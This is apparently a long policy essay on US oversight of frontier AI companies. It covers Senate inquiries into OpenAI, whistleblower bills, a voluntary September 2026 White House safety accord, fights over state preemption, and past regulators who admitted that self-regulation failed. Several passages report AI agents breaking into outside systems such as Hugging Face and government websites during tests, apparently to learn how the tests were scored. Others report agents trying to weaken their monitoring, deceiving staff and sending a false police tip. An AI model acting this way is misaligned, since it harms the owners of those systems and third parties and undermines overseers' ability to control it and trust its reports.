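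David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, said he had seen "very little clear progress" on the White House commitments. He also said that people at two or more of the biggest technology companies used a metaphor in which regulators are a bear that chases a group of people and eats the slowest. By this reasoning, a company only needs to handle safety slightly better than its worst competitor.

Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, asked about the agreements that the AI Safety Institute had announced with OpenAI and Anthropic. Toner welcomed them but had not seen the details, and said their success would depend on what the institute could access and when. She expected much of the testing to happen in private, which she thought reasonable, so Congress would have to ask the institute whether the arrangement was working.

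### What came of the inquiries

OpenAI's former employees gained the most because, according to the company's written statements, they could now criticize it without risking their vested equity. Congress deserves only part of the credit. The senators got OpenAI to confirm the change in writing, but the company had begun releasing people from their non-disparagement agreements in May, after the Vox report and two months before the first letter.

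The letters probably did not cause the agreement on government testing either. Altman said OpenAI had already been working on it with the institute, and Anthropic signed a similar agreement at the same time without having received one. Still, a public statement to senators would have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to withdraw.

The inquiries also contributed to a bill. Toner had told the hearing that existing whistleblower law often protects people who report illegal conduct, but many worrying practices at AI companies are legal because so few rules apply to them. An employee who thinks a model is unsafe might have to guess whether the SEC would regard the concern as a financial matter. Luskin (2024) reported in *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* that Blumenthal agreed, saying that a company's failure to develop safety features might be unethical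 and harmful without being illegal.

On May 15, 2025, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with Schatz, Hawley, Coons, Klobuchar and Blackburn. Under the bill's text, employees would be protected for reporting "AI security vulnerabilities" as well as violations. It would have covered the kind of security weakness that Saunders described to the Senate. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, workers could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. If the company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and double the pay they had lost.

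Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee by then, but the Senate sent his bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the health committee's chairman, in support of the bill. Legisletter recorded no further action as of June 2026, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill in committee that July. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in January 2027. SB 53 has given employees in California some protection since January 2026, but no equivalent federal law covers the AI industry.

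In the summer of 2024, ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* noted that a comprehensive law was becoming less likely to pass that year as the election approached. Blumenthal told the September hearing that the text of his and Hawley's licensing bill would be available "very, very shortly". They introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act a year later.

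The legislators who wrote the letters had little power to force answers. The five senators wrote as individuals, not for a committee. Grassley was then the senior minority member of the Budget Committee, who normally cannot issue a subpoena alone. OpenAI could choose which questions to answer fully, and risked mainly bad publicity. The SEC has stronger powers, but there is no public record of it penalizing OpenAI over the exit agreements.

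Congress returned to the subject of conflicts of interest in May 2026. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about conflicts that might arise when nonprofits invest in startups and other businesses. The committee was concerned about the misuse of charitable funds, whereas Warren and Trahan had worried that Altman's investments might encourage him to release products too early.

In his July 2024 reply, Kwon also pointed to OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee, which was then reviewing the company's processes. After the Hugging Face breach two years later, Blumenthal asked Altman seven questions, one of which was about that committee.

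## The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page pledge on the safety of frontier models. It has no legal force. By then, several companies had seen AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, enter outside computer systems without permission. Two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also publicly supported binding rules.

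### Four layers of control

The pledge has two titles, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's signature came from its president, Greg Brockman, not from Sam Altman. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, which quotes most of the text, each company promised four things:

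1. internal controls to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways";
2. an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended";
4. an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

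The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. It also gives the auditor no power to delay a release and leaves open how much the auditor can see. Blumenthal had complained to Altman that same month about a report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face breach.

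Some of the promises were not new. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI's models went through "independent audits", and three years later his company promised to find an independent auditor. OpenAI had also already set up a safety committee by 2024, but it did not prevent the breach.

### What changed from the 2023 pledges

All but one of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, xAI, had already made the White House commitments of 2023. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed those commitments in July 2023, did not sign the accord.

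| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | Testing before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Role of outsiders | Test the models | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Models that break into other systems | Test for hacking ability | Ensure that it does not happen |
| Board of directors | No promise | Independent committee |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities and limitations | Not among the four layers |
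| Protection of model weights | Invest in security | Not among the four layers |
| Marking of AI-generated audio and images | Yes | Not among the four layers |
| Binding law | Pledges last until regulation takes over | "Over time, it may make sense" |

The accord improves on the 2023 text by covering training. The earlier pledge rested on the assumption that the danger began when a company released a model, but the agents in the 2026 incidents got out while companies were still testing or training them. The promise that models will not hack outside systems is also unusually definite, so a company could hardly claim to have kept it if such hacking happened again.

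The main loss under the accord is public evidence. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 signatories only because the companies had published some. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to show the report to the government or the public. Outsiders may therefore learn that a company has broken its promise only when the company discloses another incident.

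The companies also committed less firmly to future law than they had in 2023. They wrote only that it might eventually make sense to write the steps into law, and that they would take them whether or not they were required to. Zuckerberg told reporters the accord was "a start", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the best case for the arrangement. It argues that companies can change their controls as models change, that an audit may find a flaw before it hurts anyone, and that companies don't need approval from a government licensing office. It also argues that the accord is partly enforceable, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that breaks a public promise. The law firm Arnold & Porter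 makes the related point in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed.

This is true, but the FTC could punish deceptive safety claims before the accord, and it would have to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", a word the signatories left undefined. The Cato Institute itself asks who would decide whether controls are robust, and what would happen if a new laboratory refused to join. It worries more about arbitrary enforcement than weak enforcement, since an administration with no written limits on its role could punish companies it dislikes.

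The accord may also raise antitrust concerns because the signatories promised to meet regularly and set standards together, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Customers had already sued several of the companies for allegedly coordinating a slowdown. If a statute required the same standards, competitors would not have to agree on them in private.

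### What officials knew when they signed

Officials had good reason to doubt that voluntary promises would hold. In February 2026, seven months before it signed the accord, Anthropic openly dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause when it had no significant lead over a competitor. The change shows that even the company most closely associated with safety will give up a promise when competition makes it too hard to keep. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is a reason to bind all the companies at once.

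The incidents were also public. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached real outside systems during evaluations, and attributed the first three to tests it had configured wrongly. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed further cases of models breaking into or probing systems without authorization, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The systems in OpenAI's cases included American and Australian government websites.

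The companies explained most of these episodes as testing failures, not as attacks anyone had ordered. That is some comfort about their motives but less about their competence, because developers should have the most control over a model during tests.

Other warnings came from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Amodei then called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25 and announced three days later that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned of poor supervision of model tests, and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases.

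The administration had a source of information besides the companies' announcements. In June Trump had ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring. But outsiders could not judge how well it worked. In September a group of organizations asked the White House to publish its framework for these reviews, arguing that Congress needed "full access" to it while writing rules (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

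Trump signed the accord after several of the companies' safeguards had failed, whereas those safeguards had hardly been tested when the senators welcomed Altman in 2023.

### Declining rules that companies ask for

OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules on September 9, twenty days before the accord. Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, and both companies had spoken in favor of New York's law on frontier models. Trump might therefore seem to have overruled the companies rather than relied on them.

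But an official can reject companies' requests for law while believing their promises of good conduct, and Trump seems to have done roughly this. Duball reported that Trump told reporters he had seen "tremendous self-policing" by the developers and called the accord "morally binding". An official who cites the companies' good behavior as a reason not to regulate them is relying on them, even if some of them have told him that he should not.

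He also said, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," because they are so complex. But in the accord, the companies had just promised to let outside evaluators do something close to that. If Trump was right, the third layer will achieve little, and the government will have to rely on the companies' own account of their models. In November, IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, which summarizes an Indian analysis, made the same criticism, saying that Washington would depend on the companies' assurances until it could assess advanced systems for itself.

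The administration had other reasons that do not require any trust in the companies:

- Growth. On September 19 Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry.
- Doubt about the danger. Earlier that month he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax". Someone who believes this has no need of an assurance.
- Existing law. Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would "nab" those who used frontier models for harm.
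- Suspicion of the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, warned that corporations could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would act as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, gave a different justification, saying that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report and that consensus was elusive.

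Ferguson's argument is worth taking seriously, because large companies do sometimes ask for rules that only they can afford to follow. But it is an odd argument for self-regulation, because if officials think the companies are using safety to serve their own interests, they have less reason to let them write and check their own controls.

The policy was also much older than the accord, which Pichai and Musk signed in September 2026. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day in office. The accord probably gave him a better defense for a decision he had already made.

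The companies did not always ask for strict rules either. In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to a few congressional offices. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if it created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that its developer could no longer contain.

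Anthropic also wanted the bill to displace some state laws, including SB 53, which it had supported a year earlier. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

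Officials could thus find very different accounts of the companies' views. OpenAI had publicly called for mandatory rules, then signed a text that left them as a possibility for later. A president who wanted to delay regulation could find justification in that text.

### Attempts to override the states

If the federal government declines to regulate AI, states can still pass their own laws. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can remove that option and leave little beyond the companies' promises.

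Republicans in Congress first tried to block state AI regulation with a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

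The administration also intervened against a bill from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, had proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. His bill cleared a committee without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died. Republican voters did not seem to hold it against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by more than two to one (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

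Members of both parties were willing to offer preemption in exchange for federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had joined Elizabeth Warren in questioning OpenAI in 2024, released a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the suspension. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

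Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would require independent audits and incident reports. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

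Trahan has since moved away from that bargain. On November 19 she published an outline under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep more protective rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Industry's main argument for preemption is the cost of following fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a panel on December 1 that the burden falls most heavily on small businesses, Keith reported. This is a fair objection to many state AI laws but a weak one to Fiefia's bill, whose heaviest duties applied to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

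### New York, Illinois and California

The states kept legislating anyway. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the same month as Trump's order against state AI laws. The act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. SB 1047 would have set the same reporting deadline in California, where SB 53 allows 15 days.

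Crowell & Moring noted that Illinois went further by requiring safety audits. This requirement is similar to the accord's third layer, but companies face consequences for ignoring a state law that they do not face for ignoring the accord.

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets up a framework for certifying independent evaluators of AI and another that provides for a register of AI auditors. The laws address who is qualified to check AI companies, which the accord leaves the companies to decide.

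The federal government persuaded six companies to promise outside audits while it was trying to stop states from passing laws on frontier AI. If it had blocked those laws in 2025, the promise might have been the country's only rule on such audits.

### What followed the signing

The promise of an outside evaluator added little for Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators access from inside the company, which is more than the accord requires. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed Amodei's essay without making a similar pledge, so the promise was new for xAI and Google. It is not publicly clear whether any signatory has hired an auditor because of the accord, or whether the companies have held the regular meetings they promised.

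On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. The group held its first meeting in late October and is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts.

On October 16 three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Like the accord, the practices were voluntary. The agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks, and to put monitoring systems where agents cannot reach them.

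The FTC can demand evidence as well as advise. Lau and colleagues reported that in October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on the incidents and the companies' safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation began before the accord, so it is not a way of enforcing the agreement. But Ferguson now has legal power to find out whether the companies described their safeguards accurately, which Blumenthal and Hawley had been trying to learn by letter.

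That month, OpenAI reported another intrusion into an Australian government website, and then said that agents doing internal coding work had tried to weaken their monitoring systems and deceive staff. Anthropic also said its agents had misused several American government websites and sent a false tip to the police. The companies may have discovered some of these episodes because they were looking harder, and the episodes may have happened before the accord. Still, they involved the behavior that the signatories had promised to prevent.

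In the prospectus for its stock market listing, published on October 26, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus but nobody can sue over the accord as such, the company had stronger legal reasons to be frank with its future shareholders than with the president.

### Reactions in Congress and Australia

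Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach by sending Altman sixteen questions. He had heard Altman's assurances in person in 2023 and had never put much faith in self-regulation, so the breach seems to have confirmed his view more than changed it. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of agents that hack them. Hawley had preferred this remedy since his first hearing with Altman.

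Most Republicans did not follow Hawley. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, according to Lau and colleagues. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted to go much further than Hawley by banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to oversee it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, planned to push a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have done.

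The outlook changed when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 3. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were an important influence on their vote for Congress. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that his party would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Democrats have said they will examine the companies' disclosure of safety incidents, among other subjects. A bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members has also formed a caucus on AI safety, partly to investigate AI system malfunctions.

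Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will join the new House. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. But Trump can still veto a bill, and the Democrats' majorities are too small to override him without Republican votes.

Australian legislators had their own reason to question OpenAI, since its agents had entered government websites there. The government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, but in December 2025 it decided to rely mainly on existing laws and set up an AI safety institute. That decision fits a general reluctance to add regulation and does not by itself show that ministers had believed any company's promise.

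Members of the Australian parliament questioned OpenAI on October 6, 2026, four days after it disclosed the latest intrusion.

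## Regulators who later admitted that self-regulation had failed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, once trusted another young industry to regulate itself. In July 1999 it advised Congress against a general law on online privacy, but ten months later it asked for one. Financial regulators in Washington and London changed their minds about self-regulation after the 2008 banking crisis, and the head of American aviation safety made a similar admission about Boeing in 2024. Most of these regulators were criticizing a policy that others had chosen.

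### The FTC and online privacy

In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites and found that 92% of those in its main sample collected personal information, while only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC concluded that effective self-regulation had not taken hold and asked Congress for a law to protect children. Congress passed one within four months.

For adults, the commissioners decided to wait. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), the agency's own account, reports that "industry leaders had indicated their commitment to work toward self-regulatory solutions" and that the commissioners "accordingly" recommended no general law. This is clearer evidence of reliance than most of the AI cases offer, because the officials themselves linked the companies' commitment to the decision not to recommend a law. The commissioners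 also kept some pressure on the industry by giving Congress a model law to consider if self-regulation failed.

More than eighty companies and trade associations had formed the Online Privacy Alliance, which published guidelines in June 1998 but did not monitor its members or punish them for breaches. Other groups ran seal programs, which let a website display a badge if it followed a privacy code and accepted some checks. The largest, TRUSTe, had about 500 licensees by mid-1999.

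The FTC judged the industry's progress that year from two surveys by Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown University. Industry funded both, and the agency's staff worked from her reports without seeing the underlying data. She checked whether sites had posted anything about four principles: notice of what a site does with personal information, choice over its use, access to one's own data, and security. Only 10% of the busy sites in her main sample had posted something about all four, compared with 22% of the hundred busiest.

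The FTC nonetheless told Congress that legislation was "not appropriate at this time". Its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, said that effective self-regulation was still the best way to protect privacy and that the industry had made real progress, Chalmers reported. Commissioner Sheila Anthony disagreed, saying that progress had been "far too slow" and that notices were not enough "if the privacy practices themselves are toothless". Commissioner Orson Swindle complained that the report gave the companies too little credit, but he warned them that if they failed, many people were eager to regulate.

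Pitofsky had given the industry a B+ for its improvement, but Ed Markey, then a House member and now a senator, said it deserved "a big fat F", according to American Banker's *FTC Chairman*.

The FTC had promised to check again, and it conducted its own survey in February and March 2000. It drew a random sample of 335 websites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and separately examined 91 of the 100 busiest sites. One group of staff checked what information each site collected and printed every privacy statement they found. A second group looked for cookies placed by outside companies, and a third scored the printed statements against the four principles. *Privacy Online* (2000) reports the results, which appear below with those of the earlier surveys.

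| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample: collected personal information | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Main sample: posted any privacy disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Main sample: addressed all four principles | Not reported | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites: posted any privacy disclosure | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Busiest sites: addressed all four principles | Not reported | 22% | 42% |

The rise in disclosure from 14% to 66% overstates the improvement. The 1998 sample came from a register of American commercial sites of every size, whereas the later samples covered only busy ones. The surveys also counted a single line such as "This is a secure order form" as a disclosure. Only 8% of the 2000 sample displayed a seal from one of the programs that were the industry's main means of enforcement.

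Pitofsky now said that the industry's efforts "have not been enough", according to InternetNews' *FTC Recommends Privacy Legislation*. The commissioners voted three to two to ask Congress to make consumer websites follow all four principles and to let an agency write the detailed rules. On their account, the industry had not made good enough use of the time they had given it. They did not say that their 1999 advice had been wrong.

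Swindle voted against the report, which he called "embarrassingly flawed." In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he noted that the 2000 survey set a stricter test than Culnan's. On the closest available comparison, the share of sites addressing all four principles had risen in a year from 10% to 25%, and from 22% to 57% among the busiest sites. He also complained that the majority had ignored the cost of a law, and asked when self-regulation had ever ensured that every company in an industry would follow its standards.

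He was right about the comparison. Self-regulation was improving quickly, and the majority's summary did not show how quickly. But even by his figures, three-quarters of the busy sites still fell short after two years of encouragement. He also objected that the survey measured what sites claimed, not what they did. That could also have counted against the industry, because some sites may not have kept their posted promises.

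The commissioners were less divided than the vote suggests, since four of the five wanted Congress to legislate. In his statement, *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), Thomas Leary, the other dissenter, proposed a law that would require clear notices, both online and offline, and leave most of the rest to informed customers.

Congress did not pass the law. In October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, said there were good arguments for legislation but it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation", according to the FTC. He promised to enforce existing law more vigorously instead. Anthony (2001), in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commission's Privacy Agenda*, replied that Muris had not made the case for abandoning the recommendation and that the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate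 itself.

In 2012 the FTC again recommended that Congress consider a general privacy law. The Cato Institute's *FTC Issues Groundhog Report on Privacy* mocked the repetition and argued that the internet had done well without such a law. Admitting that self-regulation has failed does not give an agency new powers, and its next chairman can withdraw the request for legislation.

### The SEC and the investment banks

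In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began supervising the parent companies of Wall Street's largest investment banks under a voluntary scheme, the Consolidated Supervised Entities program. It covered Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The SEC already regulated their brokerage subsidiaries by law, but a 1999 statute had left no agency responsible for supervising the parent companies.

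The banks had their own reasons to volunteer. Joining the program let their European operations avoid European Union supervision, according to SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority*. It also let them use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital their brokerages needed. In effect, the SEC accepted the banks' measurements of their own risks in exchange for a view of the whole company.

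Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase. Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15. Eight days later Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told the Senate Banking Committee that voluntary regulation did not work, as InvestmentNews' *Cox* (2008) reported. On September 26 he closed the SEC's voluntary CSE program for supervising investment banks. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (Cox, 2008), he said the past six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He said the program had less authority and effect because banks could withdraw whenever they liked. He called it "fundamentally flawed from the beginning", according to the Daily Herald.

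Cox's predecessor began the program, as CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?* pointed out, but Cox had run it for three years. He was also responding to two reports that the SEC's inspector general published that day. They faulted the agency's oversight of Bear Stearns and its reviews of brokers' risk assessments, according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. Cox attributed their main findings to the SEC's lack of specific legal authority, putting much of the blame on Congress.

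That defense is only partly convincing. A supervisor may well hesitate to press a bank that can leave the program, but a lack of legal power does not explain why SEC staff, who could see the bank's records, gave so little weight to the warning signs. The inspector general also found that Bear Stearns had met the program's capital and liquidity requirements, so a statute enforcing the same requirements would not have saved it.

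When Cox closed the program, it had no independent investment banks left to supervise. Bear Stearns and Lehman had collapsed, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve's compulsory supervision. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act abolished the legal basis for this kind of voluntary supervision.

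### Alan Greenspan and the banks' self-interest

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, relied less on anyone's promises than on the theory that banks would control their own risks because their shareholders would lose most if they did not. He opposed new regulation of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. He also made little use of a 1994 law that let the Federal Reserve ban unfair mortgage lending.

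On October 23, 2008, Greenspan testified to the House Oversight Committee alongside Cox. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Dr. Alan Greenspan* (2008), he wrote that people who had looked to lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself especially, were in "a state of shocked disbelief". Henry Waxman, the committee's Democratic chairman, then asked whether his ideology had led him to bad decisions. In the exchange, which The Washington Times (2008) reproduced, Greenspan said he had found "a flaw" in his view of how the world works and had "made a mistake in presuming that the self-interests of organizations" would lead banks to protect their own shareholders.

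Greenspan conceded less than the headlines suggested. *Greenspan Concedes to 'Flaw' in His Market Ideology* (Lanman and Matthews, 2008) reports that he said he had been only "partially" wrong to oppose regulating derivatives. He accepted that credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, had serious problems, but thought most other derivatives were working well. *Greenspan denies blame for crisis, admits 'flaw'* (Washington Examiner, 2008) reports that he also denied the crisis was his fault. He predicted that frightened investors would restrain the markets more than any new regulation then under discussion.

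Greenspan did support one new rule, though he said he would have preferred to do without it. It would require firms that package loans into securities to keep a meaningful share of them, so that the firms would also lose money if the loans went bad. The Dodd-Frank Act included a similar requirement and required many derivatives trades to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and demand collateral from both. It also gave a new consumer agency most of the mortgage powers that Greenspan had barely used.

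Alan Greenspan said he was shocked because he had gone "40 years or more with very considerable evidence" that his view worked exceptionally well. The officials who accepted AI companies' commitments in 2023 had no comparable record, good or bad.

### Britain's Financial Services Authority

Before 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks, acted on similar beliefs. According to The Independent, it believed that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers and directors are better placed than regulators to identify its risks. FSA supervisors therefore checked whether a bank had proper systems and controls, and mostly left its strategy to the board.

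In September 2007 customers queued to take their money out of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied on short-term market borrowing. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* treats Northern Rock's failure as the catalyst for change at the Financial Services Authority (FSA). A year after the run, the government had to rescue much larger banks, including the Royal Bank of Scotland.

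Adair Turner became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, in the middle of the crisis. On February 25, 2009, he told the committee that the agency had followed a philosophy of regulation "which I think in retrospect was wrong", according to Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2009). He said it had not seen questions about a bank's strategy as part of its job. He also blamed political pressure on the FSA to regulate more lightly.

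Turner set out his reasons at length the following month in *The Turner Review*. He wrote of an "exaggerated faith in rational and self-correcting markets", according to the FSA's announcement, carried in Mondo Visione's *The Financial Services Authority Publishes "The Turner Review* (2009). He added that market discipline of banks' strategies had "often proved ineffective", according to MPA's *Lord Turner says regulation can no longer be based on rational*.

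Turner had arrived after most of the damage, which made it easier for him to condemn a philosophy that others had adopted. But Hector Sants, the chief executive, had been at the FSA since 2004, and he was just as blunt. In a speech that March, he said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

The FSA already had the legal powers to change its approach without waiting for Parliament. It adopted what it called "intensive supervision" of the largest firms. According to Travers Smith's *The Turner Review detailed assessment*, supervisors would trust managers' judgment less, examine business models themselves and require changes where necessary. The Treasury and the FSA also tightened the rules on capital and liquidity. Parliament still abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided its work between two new regulators.

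### The FAA and Boeing

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. That June, FlightGlobal reported, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) head Michael Whitaker told the Senate Commerce Committee that his agency's approach had been "too hands-off, too focused on paperwork audits, and not focused enough on inspections". According to Roll Call's *FAA's Whitaker says agency too hands off on Boeing* (2024), he confirmed senators' concerns that the FAA had been too lenient while Boeing's quality control slipped.

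Whitaker was talking about how the FAA inspected Boeing's factories, not admitting a mistake about the separate practice of letting Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. That practice drew heavy criticism after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. *FAA Oversight of Aviation Manufacturing* (Whitaker, 2024), the official text of his statement, is also about Boeing's production. He had taken over the FAA less than three months before the blowout.

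Whitaker said the FAA had permanently changed its approach, and the agency stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production until it was satisfied with the company's quality control. The FAA could do this immediately because Boeing needs its approval to build and sell airliners.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of these regulators had two advantages over officials dealing with AI. Their legal powers were already in place, and a disaster had already happened.

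| Official | Power to bind the companies | Chose the original policy? | What preceded the admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitofsky, FTC | Only against deception and over children's data | Yes | A survey |
| Cox, SEC | Over brokerages, not their parent companies | No, but ran it for three years | Two investment banks had failed |
| Greenspan, Federal Reserve | Yes on mortgages, but most derivatives were outside its control | Yes | A financial crisis |
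| Turner, FSA | Yes | No | Several banks had failed |
| Whitaker, FAA | Yes | No | A panel had blown out in flight |

The FTC told Congress in 2000 that it generally lacked the authority to make websites adopt privacy policies. It could act against a company that broke a policy it had posted, which is roughly its position today toward an AI company that misdescribes its safety tests. Cox had even less authority over the parent banks. Britain's AISI is in a similar position to both, since it depends on developers' permission. Cox complained that banks could leave at will, and the same is true of developers under the Bletchley testing agreement, as Matt Clifford acknowledged.

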